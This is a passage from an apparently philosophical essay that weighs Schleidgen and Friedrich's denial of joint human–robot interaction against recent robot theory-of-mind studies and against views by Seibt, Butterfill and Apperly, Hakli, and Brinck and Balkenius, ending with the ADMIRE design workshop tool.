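The most recent test is also the closest to the robots that Schleidgen and Friedrich discuss. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let models control a simulated household robot through 750 scored episodes with residents who talk and react. In one kind of episode, a resident asks for an apple, not knowing that it was rotten and has been thrown away. The robot should tell her this instead of looking for it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 83.5% of all episodes. The best models from six providers averaged 87.4% for remembering people's preferences and habits but 66.1% for theory of mind, where individual scores ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%. Joint action, which Kim and colleagues define as anticipating a partner's next move and contributing a complementary one, was also among the weaker skills. The simulator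 leaves out motor control and fine timing, so it doesn't test whether a robot could steady a stack at the right moment.

These studies bear most directly on theory-theory. A model that can usually identify who believes what, and can often act on it, has much of what a tacit psychological theory is supposed to provide, at least for simple tasks, so it is harder now than in 2022 to say that robots fall short of that account. The studies don't bear on Gallagher's condition, since a simulated robot has no body in his sense, and they don't show that a model has its own desires or fears.

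Raising a machine's scores on theory-of-mind tests may also fail to make it a better partner. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied four techniques that raise such scores. They found no reliable gains when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, coding or editing. GPT-4o improved at emotional support, but in a study with 100 people the gains were often too small for users to notice.

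### A physical robot and five people

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested a task very like the one with the blocks. A person and a robot arm sat on opposite sides of a structure and built it together, each seeing only a picture of how it should look from their own side. The robot started with four pictures that the person might have. For each one, a language model predicted what the person would do, compared this with what she had done, and adjusted the probabilities. On average, the probability of the correct picture started at 25% and rose with each of two updates. The philosopher Stegmaier, whom Schleidgen and Friedrich quote in connection with Levinas, describes understanding others as "permanent testing of interpretations", and the robot's updating is a small mechanical version of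 that.

All five participants finished the task with this robot, in 5.2 steps on average. They needed 6.4 steps when the robot used the same language model but did not estimate their goal. The difference is some evidence that modelling a partner's mind helps, but five graduate students are too few to establish it.

A third version of the robot used a policy trained by practising with another artificial player. In simulation, two such policies completed the structure every time, in five steps. When the policy was paired with people, four of the five participants gave up in frustration. Their average trust in the robot fell from 68.6 before the experiment to 57.1, whereas it rose to 84.9 with the robot that estimated their goals. This supports Schleidgen and Friedrich's claim that understanding must be mutual, since a robot can be good at a task and still be a bad partner for someone who can't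 make sense of what it is doing.

In simulations where language-model planners controlled both players, they finished only 60% of the time and needed 12 steps on average. People paired with the same kind of planner always finished, in about half as many steps, so the robot may have succeeded because the people did much of the coordinating.

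## What the denial implies for ethics, and the case for weaker standards

Schleidgen and Friedrich deny that humans and robots jointly interact, and conclude from this that it is important not to raise expectations of human–robot communication and understanding too high. They also conclude that people cannot legitimately have moral expectations of robots, and that nobody is ethically justified in treating robots as moral subjects or patients.

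Suppose a care-home resident tells a robot a secret and expects the robot to keep it. According to these conclusions, she can expect this only in the way she expects a locked drawer to stay locked. If the secret gets out, it makes no sense to reproach the robot, but she can still reproach the company that stored the recording.

Manzeschke and colleagues recall that the European Parliament once suggested electronic personhood for robots, and that a humanoid robot called Sophia received citizenship. Citizenship for a robot is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, but electronic personhood might be compatible with it, since the law already treats companies as persons without supposing that they can suffer or feel guilty.

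### From interaction to moral status

Schleidgen and Friedrich use "moral" for people's everyday beliefs, rules and values, and "ethical" for philosophical or scientific reflection on them. They think the word "interaction" matters to both. Calling robots joint interactors changes what people expect of them. If the description is correct, robots also have the responsibilities and claims of social agents.

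This makes joint interaction sufficient for moral status, but to support the conclusions, one would have to show that it is necessary. Even if everything that jointly interacts has moral status, something that can't jointly interact might have it for another reason.

Something close to this is plausible for moral subjects. We blame people for hurting others partly because they could have understood what they were doing to them, and joint interaction also requires this ability. But the ability is what matters here, not the joint interaction itself. A driver who hits a cyclist is responsible even though the two did nothing jointly.

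A being can be a moral patient without being able to interact in this demanding sense. Newborn babies and hens can't share a plan or predict a partner's next move, yet adults owe them care. A common explanation is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, whether or not it can act jointly with others. If sentience is what counts, then whether we owe a robot anything depends on whether it can suffer, which we can't learn from a theory of communication. And if a machine can meet theory-theory's conditions for interaction without feeling anything, it could be a competent partner, but on this view nobody would owe it anything.

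Schleidgen and Friedrich could reply that several of the theories they examine require desires and emotions, and that a robot without these probably can't suffer either. This would help, but they argue only that it is questionable whether robots can meet the theories' demands. A robot might also fail to meet them for a reason unrelated to suffering, such as not being embodied in Gallagher's sense. The case against a robot seal's being a moral patient therefore has to come from somewhere else, though none of this suggests that the seal suffers. Earlier in the paper they say more cautiously that the legitimacy of speaking of joint interaction "may be relevant" to moral status. That claim is easier to defend, because their denial removes one reason for giving robots moral status, which is that they are our partners.

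### Sociality by degrees

Johanna Seibt, a philosopher who works on social robotics, agrees with much of the denial. She thinks robots can't work in the full sense of the word, and that humans therefore can't work together with them. But she proposes a vocabulary for asymmetric sociality, in which the less capable party simulates what it lacks, instead of concluding that people only use robots as tools.

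To apply Seibt's framework, one divides an interaction into its parts and asks how each party realises each part. A party can realise a part fully or simulate it in one of five ways: functionally replicating, imitating, mimicking, displaying or approximating it. When a robot passes a block to a woman and nods encouragingly, it really moves the block but only simulates the encouragement, while her thanks may be entirely sincere. The result describes the exchange part by part and gives no single verdict on whether it was social.

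Seibt rejects the objection that the woman is only pretending, as if she were in a play. An actor playing Romeo who promises Juliet to come back tomorrow has promised nothing himself, because the conventions of the theatre separate Romeo's commitments from his own. Outside the theatre, behaviour is enough to perform a social act. Someone who says "I promise" while privately treating it as a game has still promised, and likewise a person who greets a robot as a joke has still done what counts as greeting.

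Schleidgen and Friedrich find asymmetric sociality implausible because they think it leads people either to lower established moral or ethical standards to suit what robots can do, or to end up with a double standard. Under that double standard, "joint interaction" means one thing between humans and another between a human and a robot.

Schleidgen and coauthors don't say much about how our standards would be lowered, but Seibt describes a version of the worry that other critics have raised. At present we can criticise a friend for going through the motions of an apology. If we get used to robots that only go through the motions, we may stop expecting more from each other. This concern is serious, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, and testing it would require studying people who live with such robots. It is also a reason to describe robots' simulations accurately, which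 is the purpose of Seibt's vocabulary.

The charge of a double standard is weaker. Double standards are unfair when they treat similar cases differently, and Seibt's point is that humans and robots are not similar. We already judge a four-year-old's promise differently from an adult's and still understand what a promise is. The difference would matter if a robot that counted as a partner "to some degree" also became responsible to some degree, since a manufacturer could then shift part of the blame onto its product. But this objection depends on Schleidgen and Friedrich's assumption that interaction brings moral status with it. Without that assumption, we can speak of degrees of sociality and still hold the manufacturer fully responsible.

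Other philosophers have also looked for a middle category. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel explore whether some conversations with large language models are neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction. Strasser's position is a particular problem for the 2022 paper, which cites her for the wide range of mental states that a robot partner would need. In *From tools to social agents*, she seeks to work out the minimal conditions under which an artificial agent could take part in a joint action. Her approach rests on the claim that different beings can realise social abilities in different ways, so partners need not be alike.

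### A minimal theory of mind

One such minimal condition comes from psychology. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what someone could represent that would let her track other people's beliefs without having the concept of belief. They compare this to how someone who knows nothing about toxins can still avoid many of them by refusing food that smells foul. They ask, roughly, whether belief has "something like an odour".

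Their answer uses two simple relations. An agent *encounters* an object when it is in her field, which depends on things like distance, lighting and whether anything blocks her view. She *registers* an object at a location if that is where she most recently encountered it. Four principles connect these relations to action:

1. Bodily movements form units that are directed to goals.
2. An agent can't direct an action at an object she has not encountered.
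3. To succeed in such an action, she must register the object where it actually is.
4. If she registers it in the wrong place, she will act as if it were there.

These principles are enough to predict what the man whose daughter moved his keys will do. He last encountered the keys in the drawer, so he registers them there and will open the drawer. An onlooker who reasons like this makes the right prediction without attributing a belief to him. But registration connects an agent to an actual object and a place, so it can't represent a fear of ghosts. Butterfill and Apperly say one could add further principles, including a stand-in for desire.

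Schleidgen and Friedrich consider Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind as a way to lower the demands on robots, and reject it because it resembles Seibt's proposal. But Butterfill and Apperly developed it to explain the behavior of infants, chimpanzees, scrub-jays and human adults under mental load. They cite an experiment in which adults took longer to say where a ball was when an onlooker had a false belief about it, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to the task. This suggests that people track some beliefs automatically, while other experiments suggest that reasoning about beliefs takes attention and working memory. Butterfill and Apperly offer it as a hypothesis to test that a minimal theory of mind might account for the automatic tracking. If they are right, people sometimes rely on the minimal standard with each other, so accepting it for robots would not be special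 treatment.

A moral objection seems to me misplaced here, because whether two people stacking blocks use full beliefs or mere registrations is an empirical matter. Schleidgen and Friedrich would do better to reply that adults who use the quick method can fall back on the full one when something goes wrong, such as when a partner stops because she is offended, while a robot with only the quick method can't.

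Infants can't rely on it either, or not much, and they still help. In another experiment that Butterfill and Apperly discuss, an adult used an object for a task and then seemed to misplace it. When the adult needed it again, children of 12 and 18 months pointed to it, apparently so that the adult could finish. It is natural to say that the child and adult did something together, though a strict theorist might disagree. Nobody would hold the child responsible if the task went badly. So we can set a low standard for doing things together and still keep a high one for responsibility.

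### When people think an interaction is social

Raul Hakli instead starts from what people think. He is quoted by Schleidgen and Friedrich as saying that if people conceive of their interaction with robots as social, this should count as "prima facie evidence" that it is. Schleidgen and Friedrich disagree, because they think one must first analyse any such claim with its moral and ethical implications in view.

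Other considerations can outweigh prima facie evidence, so Hakli's view leaves room for the analysis Schleidgen and coauthors want. The source of the evidence is a more pressing problem. If a company gives a robot large eyes and a soft voice so that residents will treat it as a companion, their doing so mostly shows that the design worked. But some social facts depend on what people think. A banknote, for example, is money because people accept it as money. If being social is also partly a matter of convention, people's conception of an interaction may help to make it social, and prior analysis could not show that they were simply mistaken.

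*Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing*, which uses Seibt's classification, offers another reason to take people's impressions seriously. When people treat a robot as a social agent, they may be perceiving non-human social capacities that it really has, rather than projecting human ones that it lacks. Perceiving such capacities is called sociomorphing. A woman who notices that a robot follows her gaze to the red block has noticed something true about it. If she adds that it is eager to please her, she is probably projecting. This partly answers the complaint that people's understanding of robots is a one-way relation, but someone still has to check separately whether the robot has each capacity.

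### Equality within a task

Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, want robots to be partners, but they are at least as worried about the ethics as Schleidgen and Friedrich. They object to robots that win people over by imitating emotion, because the relationship is based on feelings the robot doesn't have, and people who come to depend on it may be hurt. Drawing on the philosopher Axel Honneth, they argue that such a robot can damage a person's self-confidence, self-respect or self-esteem. They blame the designers for this, not the robots.

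Brinck and Balkenius propose embodied recognition instead, which consists in how two parties attend and respond to each other. First, each identifies the other from movement, gaze or voice and forms expectations about what will follow. Each then confirms this, perhaps with a greeting or a slight change of course. Recognition becomes mutual when one shows that the other can influence its behaviour, and taking turns keeps it going. A robot that meets a nurse in a corridor could slow down, look at her and move to the left when she moves to the right. They say all these behaviours are within reach of robotics, although they know of no robot that fully meets the requirements.

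Human and robot are then equals in a "functional or practical" sense, limited to one task and setting. This equality carries no rights. It gives Schleidgen and Friedrich's opponents the notion of partnership they need, one that does not imply moral status.

But the limit may be hard to keep in place. Brinck and Balkenius also say that recognition changes what people expect of a robot. People stop merely predicting what it will do and begin to treat it as worth listening to and adjusting to, and they feel slighted if it looks away at the wrong moment too often. A nurse who has worked with such a robot for a year might well find it natural to blame it for a mistake. Schleidgen and Friedrich's warning about expectations applies here even if their argument about moral status fails.

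Asymmetric models of human–robot interaction may help to counter this. Engineers often draw a human and a robot as two matching boxes with arrows between them, which suggests that the two work in similar ways. An asymmetric model gives the boxes different contents. When a person points at a cup and says "cup", she may wonder what the robot knows and whether it wants to learn the word. The robot extracts features from a camera image, attaches a label to some of them and stores the result. Its main goals come from its users or the companies that made it. The home robot Jibo could do far less after its maker went out of business and its servers shut down. A drawing with two boxes would have left out the company that Jibo's owners had been dealing with all along.

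### Bringing out designers' assumptions

Expectations of robots begin with the people who design them. The workshop tool ADMIRE is meant to bring out these designers' hidden assumptions. Manzeschke and colleagues think a technology can fail because its designers' assumptions don't match those of its users.

A workshop can start from the use-case scenario, which describes what the technology is for and where people will use it. The team turns this into a diagram of who does what, then uses the diagram to work out the roles of human and machine, the abilities, deficits and needs that go with each role, and the norms and values behind them. Finally, the team asks what picture of human beings this implies and whether it wants that picture.

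Suppose a team is designing a robot to remind care-home residents to drink. In the team's diagram, the robot speaks and the resident drinks. If the resident doesn't drink, a nurse gets an alert. The robot's role is that of a supervisor, the resident's is that of someone who forgets, and the norm is that she should comply. The team has put her health above her freedom to say no, perhaps without discussing it. Someone might then suggest a button that lets her decline.

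The team reasons abductively from one step to the next, inferring whatever assumption would best explain a design choice. Manzeschke and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences are not strictly valid. The invented team, for example, might have included the alert only because a regulation required it. Manzeschke and colleagues also warn that skipping steps makes false conclusions more likely.

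Two of their four trials took place after the design work, because the users wanted to check decisions they had already made. Workshop participants included software engineers, interdisciplinary research groups, and people who work in nursing and social work. Manzeschke and colleagues say that teams may discover that their expectations contradict each other or that they have moral reservations. They conclude that the tool is effective in different settings if the organisers prepare carefully for each client. But they don't compare these teams with others that didn't use the tool, or report whether anyone changed a design as a result.
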